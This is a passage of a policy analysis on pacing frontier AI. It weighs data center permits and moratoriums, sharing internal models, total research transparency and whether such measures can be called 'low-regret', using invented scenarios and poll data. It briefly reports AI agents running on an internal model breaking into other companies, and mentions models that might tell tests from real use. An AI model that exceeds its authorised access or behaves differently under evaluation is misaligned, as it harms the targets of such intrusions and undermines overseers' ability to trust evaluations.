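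The industry's losses in 40 of 41 ballot measures probably overstate national opposition, because communities usually hold such votes when residents already object to a project. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio. People can also oppose a data center nearby without opposing data centers everywhere.

Rising energy costs are the most common complaint, so some opponents might accept a data center that paid for its own power, but others would not. Krueger cites polls in which most Americans want AI companies to pause until Congress acts, even if other countries do not pause. The ballot measures do not show how many communities would volunteer for a zone with guaranteed payments. If few did, the IFP's second recommendation would have almost no effect.

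### How the main worldviews score them

In the invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% and a month of safety research removes 3% of that risk. The middle estimate, a speedup of just under two days, adds about 0.02 percentage points to the risk. A one-year moratorium after which growth resumes from the old level delays expert-level AI by 7.1 months and lowers the risk from 20% to about 17.6%. If safety research achieves nothing, the same moratorium raises the risk to about 21%. The reduction to 17.6% is an upper estimate because safety researchers would also have less compute than they expected.

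If advanced AI would prevent 10% of deaths, the moratorium's 7.1-month delay would also lead to about 3.8 million additional deaths. The 2.4-percentage-point reduction in risk would save far more lives, roughly 200 million in expectation, but people who doubt that extra time makes AI safer would expect only the additional deaths.

| View | The IFP's recommendations | Federal moratorium |
|---|---|---|
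| Halt | No | Yes, but only as a first step, because research could continue on existing chips |
| Pace | Divided; more support with limits on research | Divided; it gains time but takes compute from customers and safety work too |
| Own country first | Yes | No |
| Normal technology | Yes, if bills fall or AI becomes cheaper to use | Mostly no |
| Delay is the harm | Yes | No |
| Industry power | Only if companies pay and communities can refuse | Yes; it protects workers and communities |

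Some people could reasonably reject both proposals. A supporter of pacing might oppose adding any research compute and also think the moratorium restricts the wrong thing. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Turner Lee and West, 2026) argues that stopping construction does not make companies accountable. The IFP objects that a ban would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new compute to solve other problems. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology might even welcome a mild slowdown. MacCarthy and Klaus, who see AI that way, think a slowdown could save companies from building data centers they cannot pay for.

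### Data centers that only run existing models

A compromise would offer fast permits only to sites that run existing models for customers. Communities would still get the payments and customers would get more access to AI, but companies could not use the new sites to train stronger systems.

Inspectors would need a way to tell whether a data center is training models or serving customers. The IFP suggests power meters, because large training runs usually draw more electricity and produce coordinated peaks, while serving customers draws less and varies less. Companies might disguise one as the other, though this could be expensive. Krueger's proposed chips would go further, since even stolen chips could run only approved models.

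Neither method is enough by itself, because approved models can also help with capabilities research. The permit would have to limit who uses the models and for what, for example by reserving the site for outside customers and giving auditors access to usage records.

If only a few sites accepted the condition, companies could move customer workloads there and use the freed chips for research, so expert-level AI would arrive almost as early as under the IFP's original plan. The condition would start to matter once the restricted sites had more compute than customers needed.

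If every new site from January 2028 had to serve outside customers only, companies could keep expanding research for about six months by moving customers from older data centers to the new ones. After that, research compute would stop growing. Expert-level AI would arrive about 5.3 months later than with no policy, but compute for customers would keep growing, so the rule would avoid the moratorium's limit on wider use. A condition attached only to optional fast permits would not have this effect, because companies could still build unrestricted sites under the ordinary rules.

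### The number that matters most

The most important unknown is how much compute each policy would add or remove. For the recommendations, this depends on how much capacity already has chips, equipment and money but is held up by permits and grid connections. Either doubling the elasticity or giving all the extra compute to research would only double the middle estimate of just under two days. The estimate ranges from zero to three weeks depending on what one believes is holding up construction.

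The delay from the moratorium likewise depends on how much compute companies could still add abroad, or install as soon as the ban ended. Depending on that amount, the delay could be less than two months or more than a year.

The Texas audit may narrow the first range. It covers every data center in the state's connection queue, which includes much of the supposedly threatened capacity. It could show how many requests are for real projects that could open if they had a connection.

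## Assessing proposals to share AI research and internal models

Sharing knowledge can both speed up and slow down AI research, so it is harder to score than a new data center, whose effect an assessor can estimate from the compute it adds. When one company's methods spread, companies that were behind can move faster. But a company that has to share a discovery gains less from making it, so it may spend less looking for the next one. Openness also helps outsiders check what companies are doing, which could make the same amount of progress less dangerous.

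The size of each effect depends on what companies share and with whom. Four proposals range from sharing test results to sharing almost everything except the trained models.

| Proposal | What companies would share | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing measurements | Test results and data on how fast models improve | Everyone |
| Access for outside researchers | Use of the best models, sometimes with tools to retrain or inspect them | Approved safety researchers and auditors |
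| Internal model transparency | Use of the models that a company's own staff use | Competing AI companies |
| Total research transparency | Code, experiments and training methods | Everyone |

### Publishing measurements

In 2023, Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that sharing test tasks, results, and descriptions of what models do well and badly significantly reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment. He would also share small improvements in the design of AI agents when these are hard to separate from the results.

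Christiano thought underestimating AI was one of the easiest ways for precautions to fail. A developer might wrongly believe, for example, that a model can't tell a test from real use. He expected outsiders to learn the most from published results, because the people building the models already know a lot about them. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration.

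His estimate of that downside was low partly because of the overhang argument described earlier. He guessed that for each day better agents sped up progress, slower progress later would offset half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day was worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. On those figures, the half day regained later roughly makes up for the full day lost early.

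That argument is weaker in 2026. If the critical period has already begun, as Amodei's account of faster progress suggests, the half day regained later may be worth no more per hour than the day lost now. Christiano also expected information to matter most in the few years after 2023, when the main danger was that AI would take people by surprise. He thought the dangers would become clearer in the longer term anyway.

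Outsiders still find it hard to tell how far AI has automated AI research. Toner and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that existing evidence, including benchmarks, was insufficient to measure or forecast this, and that well-designed transparency could help. OpenAI has since published one such measurement, a chart reproduced by Willison (2026) that shows its median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from roughly $150 in early July to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess was that spending rose because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A chart like this can show a regulator that something inside the company has changed without giving rivals enough information to build a better model.

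Some kinds of information are riskier to publish than others. A later reader of Christiano's essay thought it fine to share test results and ways of getting more out of existing models, but bad to share techniques for training base models. Automated research makes that distinction harder to defend. Clark reports that the startup Intology raised Claude Opus 5's score from 34.1% to 44.7% on a test of how well AI can improve another model, by changing only the software around Opus 5. If a company published that software, its competitors could use it to speed up their own research.

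Publishing measurements does little to discourage investment and may encourage it, since a high score attracts customers. It could still slow a race by showing each company what its rivals are doing.

### What early disclosure does to a race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum. Safety improves at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The companies may be able to limit their development to the pace of safety if each expects the other to start racing when it discovers cheating. But if new AI models stay hidden until release, a cheating company can build a lasting lead before its rival responds.

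Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, companies will not pace themselves, however quickly they learn about each other's progress. When the risk is high enough, pacing can hold however long they take to learn. At risk levels in between, pacing can hold only if they learn quickly enough. An evaluator working inside each company could help them learn sooner by reporting on unreleased models.

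We can illustrate how much this might help with invented numbers. Suppose a year of research at full speed raises a company's profits by 65% and cuts its rival's by a third. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as full-speed research, and that companies discount future profits by 15% a year. For the last column, we assume a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety.

| Delay before a rival sees new progress | Lowest yearly hazard at which pacing can hold |
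|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 3 months | 5.5% |
| 6 months | 6% |

With these numbers, immediate disclosure makes pacing possible only if the hazard is between 5% and 6% a year. Even then, it doesn't guarantee pacing. If each company expects the other to race, neither gains by slowing down, so it is still an equilibrium for both to race.

A little more transparency can also make things worse. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can permanently stop development, but neither is sure that its rival is rational enough to stop. If they trust each other very little, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may both stop early. But if each can learn somewhat sooner that the other has stopped, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed this, and they may no longer stop early. News has to arrive faster still before stopping early becomes stable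 again. A government that required disclosure might therefore do better to require prompt disclosure than to settle for a modest improvement.

### Access for outside safety researchers

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of published research and interviews with AI researchers about the access they needed. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access to the most capable systems. The paper recommends that companies offer trusted researchers a special service for running and retraining models, and more information about how they built the models.

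By 2026, outsiders also wanted to use the best models in their own work. *Model access for third-parties* (2026) predicts that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months, and uses the AI Futures Project's forecasts to show why this lag could matter more over time.

| Date in the forecast | Speedup of software research with the best internal model | With a model 3 months older | With a model 6 months older |
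|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |

These figures probably overstate what outsiders would lose, because AI helps less with many of their tasks than with software. The post proposes access for safety groups and auditors but not for rival AI companies, partly because those companies have their own models.

These proposals would mostly speed up safety research. Competitors could gain if researchers leaked what they learned, or if a service for retraining models revealed trade secrets. One commenter thought companies could manage these risks if, for example, there were one outsider with access for every five employees with access.

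The benefit can outweigh the harm from a fairly large leak. If outsiders do a fifth of all safety research and better models make them 10% more productive, total safety research rises by 2%. By the formula used earlier for paired funding, this would offset about 11 days of acceleration over 18 months. A leak would have to make frontier research more than 3% faster throughout that period to cancel the gain. A smaller speedup would be enough if some of the safety research also advances capabilities.

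Auditors need a different kind of access, because they study models and companies instead of just using the models. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member describes how limited access affected METR's Frontier Risk Report. Before asking the companies a question, METR had to show how it related to AI acting against its developers' intentions. METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss all of them. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of unlocked doors.

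Access also varies between auditors. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, while Apollo Research, another evaluator, said in the discussion of *Model access for third-parties* that it had no access to Claude Fable without strict limits on AI research tasks. Standard terms for approved auditors would improve oversight, but they would barely reduce the reward for racing because they would give competitors little.

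### Serving internal models to competitors

Internal model transparency is a proposal to change that reward by requiring any company that uses a model internally to let researchers at competing companies use it too. Its proponent argues that companies automate AI research partly to get better research tools than their rivals, so making them share the tools would remove much of the advantage.

Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has better data for training a scientific model. Under the rule, DeepMind could use Anthropic's coding model with its own data, but Anthropic would not get that data. Each company would have a reason to let others pay for better coding models and to spend its own money on something it would not have to share.

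*Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* describes a similar problem for a company that automates research. If OpenAI used each model to build the next, up to GPT-8, a follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9. The follower would take the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. A commenter in the same thread replied that companies could keep their best models internal or limit how much outsiders use them. Internal model transparency would remove those defenses.

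The proposal's author concedes that it would probably speed up overall AI progress at first, because companies that had fallen behind could compete again. Having more companies near the frontier could also make a later slowdown harder to arrange and, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, push companies to favor speed over safety.

Speeding up companies behind the frontier, whether with shared research and models or extra compute, doesn't necessarily make the most capable system arrive sooner. But a sharing rule could also speed up the leader by letting it use its rivals' models, so an assessor should estimate the effect on the frontier separately from the effect on the average company.

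The incentive to invest would weaken, but companies would still want to build coding models because they bring in a lot of revenue. Companies might technically comply with the rule by offering a weakened version or charging competitors a prohibitive price. Regulators would have to prevent both and decide which companies qualify for access.

Sharing internal models could improve oversight, because safety teams at rival companies have the skill to test a model and a commercial reason to report its faults. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July ran on an internal model. Researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have found the problem sooner with access to that model.

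If a rule applied only to American companies, Chinese companies could automate research without sharing their models, and the United States would lose some of its lead. The author thinks China might join a wider agreement because countries that are behind benefit most from sharing. Inspectors would mainly need to confirm that each company gave competitors access to the same model its own researchers used, which is simpler than monitoring every data center.

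Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggests a stricter rule for the leading company. He argues that if the company with the best model says AI development should slow down, it should prevent its own organization from using that model for frontier research, while others keep access. This would slow the leader directly, but a follower could eventually overtake it, and the ban would then have to apply to the new leader. Howard does not want to slow AI research and cares more about spreading access and power.

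### Making nearly all AI research public

The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes much further. It proposes "total research transparency", under which the public could see almost all the code, experiments and training methods behind frontier AI. Anyone could buy compute in the research data centers and run experiments on unfinished models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, presented this in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox as an alternative to competing projects that keep their research secret.

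The models' weights and some training data would stay private. To make theft harder, the data centers would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, ten terabytes of weights would take almost four months to copy, even if nothing else were being sent.

Publication would still help secret projects that broke the agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project gives very rough estimates of how much progress in algorithms would leak under three arrangements.

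| Arrangement | Who could see new methods | Share that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at secure sites; the public sees redacted reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only researchers and auditors who stay on site and can't communicate with outsiders | 14% |

Making research public does not leak everything, because some advances depend on enormous data sets that would not all be public. The project's members say they are not security experts and would welcome forecasts from people who are.

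It argues for full openness despite the leaks, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater concern than secret projects. Officials would have to decide which methods are too dangerous to allow. If only the companies and a few auditors understood the research, officials would depend on experts with a financial interest in the answer. Publication would let academics and rival companies challenge a safety claim, let far more people work on alignment, and make it harder for a company to train secret loyalties into a model.

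The AI Futures Project also expects a secret project to have little compute. One of its scenarios gives such a project the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, compared with about 100 million for open AI research. With Gan's elasticity of 0.5, 200 times less compute would make research about 14 times slower. But the AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that many of its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

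### Restrictions on new methods

The AI Futures Project hoped openness would slow the search for better algorithms, because a company couldn't keep a discovery to itself. Participants in a discussion of its proposal, Plan A, doubted this. They argued that the first company to use a method would still have a head start, and that researchers might work harder if they could publish, since companies have long used publication to attract talent. According to a participant, one of Plan A's authors found the argument about publishing compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

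The plan therefore relies on governments to restrict new research. They would ban methods they considered unsafe and steer companies toward making progress through larger training runs. If companies did improve their methods, governments would favor advances that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks.

The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a dispute of this kind. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let AI learn on the job from relatively little data. Other companies and nonprofits quickly notice, and people around the world argue about it. One critic objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes.

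Another critic imagined an Indian company publishing too little about a new training method. In this scenario, foreign regulators are slow to notice, and by the time they object, European and American companies have copied the method. The critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather control chips because they are physical objects.

Based on the leak estimates, openness would leak about as much in total as filtered transparency if openness itself made algorithmic progress 30% slower, since 70% of 67 is 47. It would have to make progress 79% slower to match algorithmic security. A government could restrict research under any of the three arrangements, so this comparison should count only the extra slowdown that openness causes. If most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, openness will probably leak more than either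 alternative, and better oversight would have to justify the extra leakage.

The commenter who wants penalties for sharing new discoveries argued that most technical progress comes from such sharing. As an example, the commenter pointed out that Google shared the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success. But secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge safety claims. If only the American and Chinese governments knew an efficient way to build superintelligence, each could also use it without the other knowing.

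A METR staff member writing in Planned Obsolescence liked the idea of total research transparency, but said it would essentially wipe out very valuable intellectual property at AI companies and give up much of the American lead. The staff member expected a more limited system of outside auditing instead. Total transparency would also leave many more developers close to the frontier if an agreement with China later collapsed.

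### Short-run and long-run effects

Companies can use shared knowledge almost at once, but they take longer to change their investment plans. A sharing rule can therefore bring some capabilities forward and delay later ones.

Suppose a rule like internal model transparency takes effect at the start of Gan's 18-month scenario. Using rivals' models makes the leading company's research 5% faster throughout. After six months, the company responds to the weaker incentive by putting 20% less compute into capabilities research than it otherwise would. Both percentages are invented.

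| When a capability would have arrived without the rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Month 6 | 7 days sooner |
| Month 12 | 4 days later |
| Month 18 | 13 days later |

The rule brings forward capabilities due before about month 10 and delays those due later. It also adds about 20 days between the capabilities due in months 6 and 18. Someone who thinks the greatest danger comes near the end would therefore favor the rule, but might not if they thought the month-6 system was already dangerous.

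For the two effects to cancel out by month 18, the company would have to cut research compute by 9% if it responded immediately, 12% if it took six months to respond, or 20% if it took a year. With no cut, the expert-level system would arrive about 16 days sooner.

Experience so far gives little reason to expect a large cut in investment. American companies have kept investing heavily even though Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of American ones. But these competitors copied only part of what the leaders had, and only after release. A rule that gave them the leaders' internal models immediately would do more to weaken the incentive to invest.

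Company accounts would provide better evidence. If the incentive effect is larger, leading companies should reduce the share of compute and staff they devote to automating research, compared with their earlier plans or with similar companies outside the rule. The most capable models should also improve more slowly than expected from the growth in compute. A smaller gap between companies would not be enough evidence of this effect, because followers could catch up without the leader slowing down.

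Governments could require companies to report these figures before imposing any stronger form of sharing. They could then try internal model transparency for a limited period. This would be easier to reverse than publication, although competitors would keep whatever they had built with the shared models. The trial would have to last long enough for companies to change their budgets, because in the example, a regulator who judged the rule after six months would see only the acceleration.

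## When such a measure can be called uncontroversial

The IFP called its 23 recommendations low-regret, and other authors have called their proposals win-win or nonpartisan. Such labels suggest that a government can adopt a measure now and leave the larger argument about AI for later. Whether it can do so with a measure that speeds up frontier AI depends on what the label means.

### Four different claims

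Someone who calls a measure uncontroversial could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Few people object | Polls, public comments and votes by people who know the estimated acceleration | Polls that mention only the other benefits |
| Every major worldview gains | A separate assessment by each group's own beliefs, which members of the group accept | Agreement among the sponsors |
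| Little is lost if the assumptions fail | An estimate of the harm in each plausible state of the world | An estimate for the state the sponsors expect |
| The measure is easy to pass | Vote counts, a budget, and leaders willing to schedule the bill | General approval |

One of these claims can be true of a measure while another is false. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) found almost no public disagreement with the idea of testing frontier models more. Yet they say a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to set up federal evaluations has had no serious chance of becoming law. A Biden-era reporting rule would have been even less burdensome, requiring about five companies to each email the Commerce Department once every few months. None of them objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the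 executive order on AI.

A measure may also become law with little trouble while people who study it disagree about whether it helps. The MATCH Act, for example, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The IFP expected lawmakers to put it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass, but Marsh isn't sure that such controls reduce risk overall.

A measure that appeals to people with different worldviews can still face opposition. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) proposed a public system for tracking AI incidents. The system should appeal both to people who fear human extinction and to people who care mainly about present harms, but Arnold and Toner still expected serious opposition, based on the recent history of disclosure rules in cybersecurity.

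### The IFP's five criteria

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, write that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially since governments might regulate badly. They therefore look for measures that make sense despite this doubt. A measure should:

1. target only those AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
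2. slow the diffusion of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
5. avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies

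Much of the list easily meets these criteria. The IFP wants $80 million a year for an early-warning system for new pathogens, which would be useful in any pandemic. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models. Both sums are a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI.

The recommendations on electricity and data centers also meet the criteria, but mostly because the criteria guard against overregulation, and a measure that only adds capacity can hardly fail them. Neither recommendation restricts AI development, so both meet the first criterion. More data centers would speed up diffusion, and more power would be useful whatever happens to AI research. Careful and careless companies could both use the new capacity. The only new bodies would deal with grids and building sites.

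### When acceleration causes regret

The third criterion covers the case in which automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous, but people who regret having accelerated AI will usually do so in the case where it is dangerous. The table shows how much better or worse each of three measures would make things. It assumes, as before, that advanced AI would prevent 10% of ordinary deaths. Where the danger is real, the next step carries a 20% risk of extinction, and state risk is 0.2% a month. A month of safety research removes either 3% of the danger ahead or none of it.

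| Measure | No serious danger | Real danger, and safety research helps | Real danger, and safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budget for CAISI | Small cost to taxpayers | Little regret, unless officials misuse it | Small cost to taxpayers |
| IFP's electricity and data center recommendations | Save about 30,000 lives | Cost about 1.7 million lives | Save about 800,000 lives |
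| One-year data center moratorium | Costs about 3.8 million lives | Saves about 200 million lives | Costs about 100 million lives |

The figures for lives are expected values among people alive today. They use the middle estimate for the recommendations, a speedup of just under two days, and assume that computing power resumes growing from its old level after the moratorium. They leave out electricity bills and cheaper access to existing AI.

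The IFP's third criterion covers only the "no serious danger" column, where the two recommendations do well and the moratorium does badly, so it is easy to see why the IFP would call the recommendations low-regret. But they cause a large expected loss if the danger is real and researchers could have used the time. For someone certain of the danger, the recommendations save lives on balance only if safety research is more than twice as likely to fail as to help.

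The IFP could answer that the recommendations help in a dangerous world too. It argues that opposition to data centers could weaken the United States against its rivals and in negotiations over automated research. But the recommendations would probably add only a few days to the American lead. Marsh also points out that an agreement becomes harder to verify as the world's compute grows.

*Nonpartisan AI safety*, a post on an AI safety forum, suggests a stricter test that covers both cases. A research program should produce critically useful results even if AI isn't dangerous, and if AI is dangerous, the program's success should probably be enough to prevent disaster. One example is research on how to stop an AI from breaking the law while it carries out a user's instructions. Few policies could prevent disaster alone, so a fairer version for policies would require only that a measure not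 make things noticeably worse if AI is dangerous. The larger CAISI budget would probably pass. The two infrastructure recommendations would not, unless one expects very little benefit from extra time.

### Reasons to accept the label

Most people would notice a lower electricity bill more readily than a delay of two days. Some towns also want the investment. According to the IFP, Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a moratorium because it made no exception for a data center that the town of Jay supported. The project would have reused a closed paper mill's infrastructure and replaced some of the lost jobs and tax revenue. If a measure helps many people and barely accelerates AI research, insisting on a debate about extinction could delay those benefits for little reason.

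Agreement on a modest measure can also lead to further cooperation. Arnold and Toner argued that feuding between people who fear extinction and people who focus on present harms had left technology lobbyists with little opposition. They thought the two groups could support the same policies for different reasons, and that unlikely allies often have great influence in Washington. They suggested more expertise in government, better ways to measure AI, independent audits, incident tracking, disclosure rules and clear liability.

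None of these would give frontier companies more compute or researchers, so the argument offers only limited support for a permit reform. *Nonpartisan AI safety* cites the economist Robin Hanson's advice to "pull sideways" on polarized issues, meaning in a direction nobody is fighting over. People are already fighting over the speed of AI, so a measure that changes it doesn't fit that advice.

Blocking every measure can also lead to worse policy later. Winter and Bullock warn that an unprepared government may react to a crisis with rules that harm industry without helping the public. They also think overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because cheap nuclear energy would have replaced air-polluting sources. The IFP offers its industrial zones as an alternative to moratoriums, and a legislature with no alternative ready might well choose a moratorium.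 But the alternative could equally be a zone that limits how companies use the compute.

### Reasons to reject it

Sponsors of chip subsidies, research funding, visas and faster permits can each truthfully say that their own measure hardly matters, but the small accelerations add up. Calling each measure uncontroversial makes it less likely that anyone will assess their combined effect.

People who object to acceleration may also get nothing in return. The IFP's full package offers them a lot, including whistleblower protections, incident reports and technology for verifying agreements. But Congress could pass the recommendations separately, and AI companies have reason to lobby hardest for power and permits. Marsh suggests tying acceleration to safeguards. A government could relax its rules for new data centers on the condition that owners can quickly convert them to run only approved models.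 This would give people who fear the extra compute a way to restrain it.

Capacity is also hard to withdraw. Winter and Bullock warn against early regulation partly because regulatory regimes are "stickier" than people expect, and the same is true of a power plant or a data center, because its owners, lenders, workers and customers would resist closing it. A government could make closure easier by planning for it during construction. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, proposed that large computing clusters have a power cutoff that doesn't depend on a network, which he believed most data centers lacked.

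The strongest objection is that the label presents a judgment about risk as neutral. To call the infrastructure recommendations low-regret, one has to believe that the danger is small, that extra time would achieve little, or that other benefits outweigh a loss of up to about three weeks. Each belief is reasonable, but many people reject all three. Critics of corporate power have a similar complaint. The AI Now Institute says the movement to build more housing, power and infrastructure has a "seemingly benign focus" on supply that gives AI companies a convenient reason to use more energy.

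### Where others draw the line

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid overregulating for now and build up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if they later have to. Unlike the IFP, they would let governments spend almost unlimited money on preparation, because even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless could be worth its cost if AI changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The only drawback they consider serious is harm to innovation.

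A measure fails this standard if it significantly slows innovation, but not if it speeds up frontier AI. This omission matters little for the proposals made alongside the standard, such as reporting rules, whistleblower protections and government hiring, because they would barely change the pace of research. It would matter if someone applied the standard to approving a power plant, which could speed up frontier AI.

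Winter and Bullock also appeal to people who want much stronger action. They wrote in April 2026 that neither a treaty against frontier AI nor a moratorium on data centers had a realistic chance of becoming law soon, so supporters of those policies should back modest preparation in the meantime. Three months later, New York paused permits for the largest data centers for one year. This is far from a national moratorium, but it shows how quickly a judgment about what can pass may go out of date. The argument also works only for measures that leave stronger ones possible. Someone who hopes for a halt is no worse off if officials learn more about AI, but a permit reform would leave more compute to shut down.

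Marsh tests proposals by imagining how they would play out under each of the four plans described earlier. Many that look good at first become confusing, and only a few leave him "entirely comfortable". These are the chip register, the method of converting data centers, and a joint committee of Congress, perhaps limited to two years, that could question company leaders and study how to prepare for rapid AI progress. He lists five policies whose overall effect he can't determine. Three of them are close to items on the IFP's low-regret list: export controls on chips, export controls on chipmaking equipment, and data centers secure enough to withstand a hostile state.

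Muehlhauser, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, was even more careful about what he left out of his 12 ideas, which included licenses for frontier models, security requirements and incident reporting. In a footnote he explained why he had omitted several popular options. He thought export controls on hardware had both advantages and drawbacks, but might be a necessary complement to some of his ideas. He suspected that a national research cloud, which would give more researchers access to large amounts of compute, would do harm by speeding up AI research and letting more people train dangerous models.

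He grouped chip subsidies and government funding for AI research as "US boosting". A year earlier he had weakly favored them, but new analyses had since led him to lean weakly toward thinking they do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring advanced AI sooner. He said more analysis could change his mind again. Skilled immigration might be an exception because it moves talent instead of creating it, but he wasn't sure, since researchers might advance AI faster in the United States than elsewhere.

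Muehlhauser also left out policies that would slow AI without helping in any other way, such as a law barring developers from relying on fair use to train models on copyrighted text. He thought being able to slow AI in the most dangerous period was more important than slowing it in 2023. Three years later, *Pacing the Frontier* called for a similar ability.

| Measure | IFP | Winter and Bullock | Marsh | Muehlhauser |
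|---|---|---|---|---|
| More AI expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Yes, with slight doubts | Not listed |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| A register of AI chips | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Strong security against theft | Yes | Yes | Unsure | Yes |
| Export controls on chips | Yes | Not listed | Unsure | Left out; saw pros and cons |
| More AI capacity at home | Yes, through power and data centers | Not listed | Wary of measures that help the country race | Left out; leaned weakly against subsidies |

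These authors mostly agree on measures that would give governments more information about AI. They disagree most about measures that change who has compute and how much. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety advocacy group, supports faster permits for AI chip manufacturers as well as stricter export controls. Its support shows that some people who take the danger seriously accept such a measure, but it doesn't show that the rest do.

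### What experts and the public think

Many experts take the danger seriously. Muehlhauser justified "ambitious and thoughtful regulation" by citing a survey in which half of the AI experts who responded saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The survey is at least three years old, but it still shows that an assessor can't leave out the case in which the danger is real. It doesn't show what experts think of any particular policy, and Muehlhauser wrote that many experts supported and many opposed each of his 12 policy ideas.

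In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too quickly. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

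Earlier polls had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly, and 16% weren't sure. In a YouGov poll (2026) in early May, 71% said AI was advancing too fast and 2% said too slow. By the start of June, the share who said too slow was 1%, and 66% of Republicans said too fast. That is higher than AP-NORC's figure for Republicans in September, but the two organizations use different questions and samples, so the difference may not reflect a change of opinion.

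These results make it hard to claim that few people would object to a measure whose purpose is to speed up AI, but they don't show how people would view a measure that speeds it up slightly as a side effect. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still accept two days of acceleration for a lower electricity bill. To learn how many people would accept that trade, a pollster would have to tell them both the benefit and the estimated acceleration, and perhaps the high estimate of three weeks as well.

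People's priorities also suggest which arguments would persuade them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half say the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. According to AP-NORC, Democrats and Republicans have similar views on the importance of human control and of innovation, but differ more over competition with other countries. The American lead over China, the IFP's main reason for building more data centers, is therefore one of the weaker arguments for presenting the measure as common ground.

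Conditions on the measure may not reassure everyone either. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well. People who don't trust the government may doubt that it would enforce a limit on how companies use new compute.

### A test for assessors

An assessor can check the label in five steps.

1. Say which of the four claims the sponsors are making, and use only evidence that bears on it.
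2. Estimate the acceleration as a range, and add it to the total from similar measures.
3. Estimate the loss if the danger is real and safety research could have used the time.
4. Give these estimates to people from each major worldview and ask whether they accept the measure, either as it stands or in return for something else.
5. Find out whether a later government could reverse the measure, and whether a redesign would keep most of the benefits with less acceleration.

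A measure can be called uncontroversial without qualification if even the high estimate of how much it would accelerate research is negligible, or if the people who most value the time that would be lost accept it anyway. If only a narrower claim is true, its sponsors can make that claim instead, for example that a bill has enough votes to pass. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show what effects the bill would have.

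The larger budget for CAISI is close to uncontroversial, because it would barely speed up research and Congress could cut it again. But the IFP also suggests that CAISI could subsidize compute for companies' alignment teams. That would free up compute for capabilities research unless the contract required companies to keep up their existing safety work.

The recommendations on electricity and data centers fail in their present form. Supporters of a halt would reject them, the capacity would last for decades, and a requirement that sites be ready for conversion would preserve most of the benefits. Congress might still be right to adopt them. When a measure fails the test, its sponsors should disclose:

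- the estimated acceleration, with its range and the fact that would change it most
- the running total from similar measures
- the conditions under which they would regret the measure
- who objects, with the reasons in the objectors' own words
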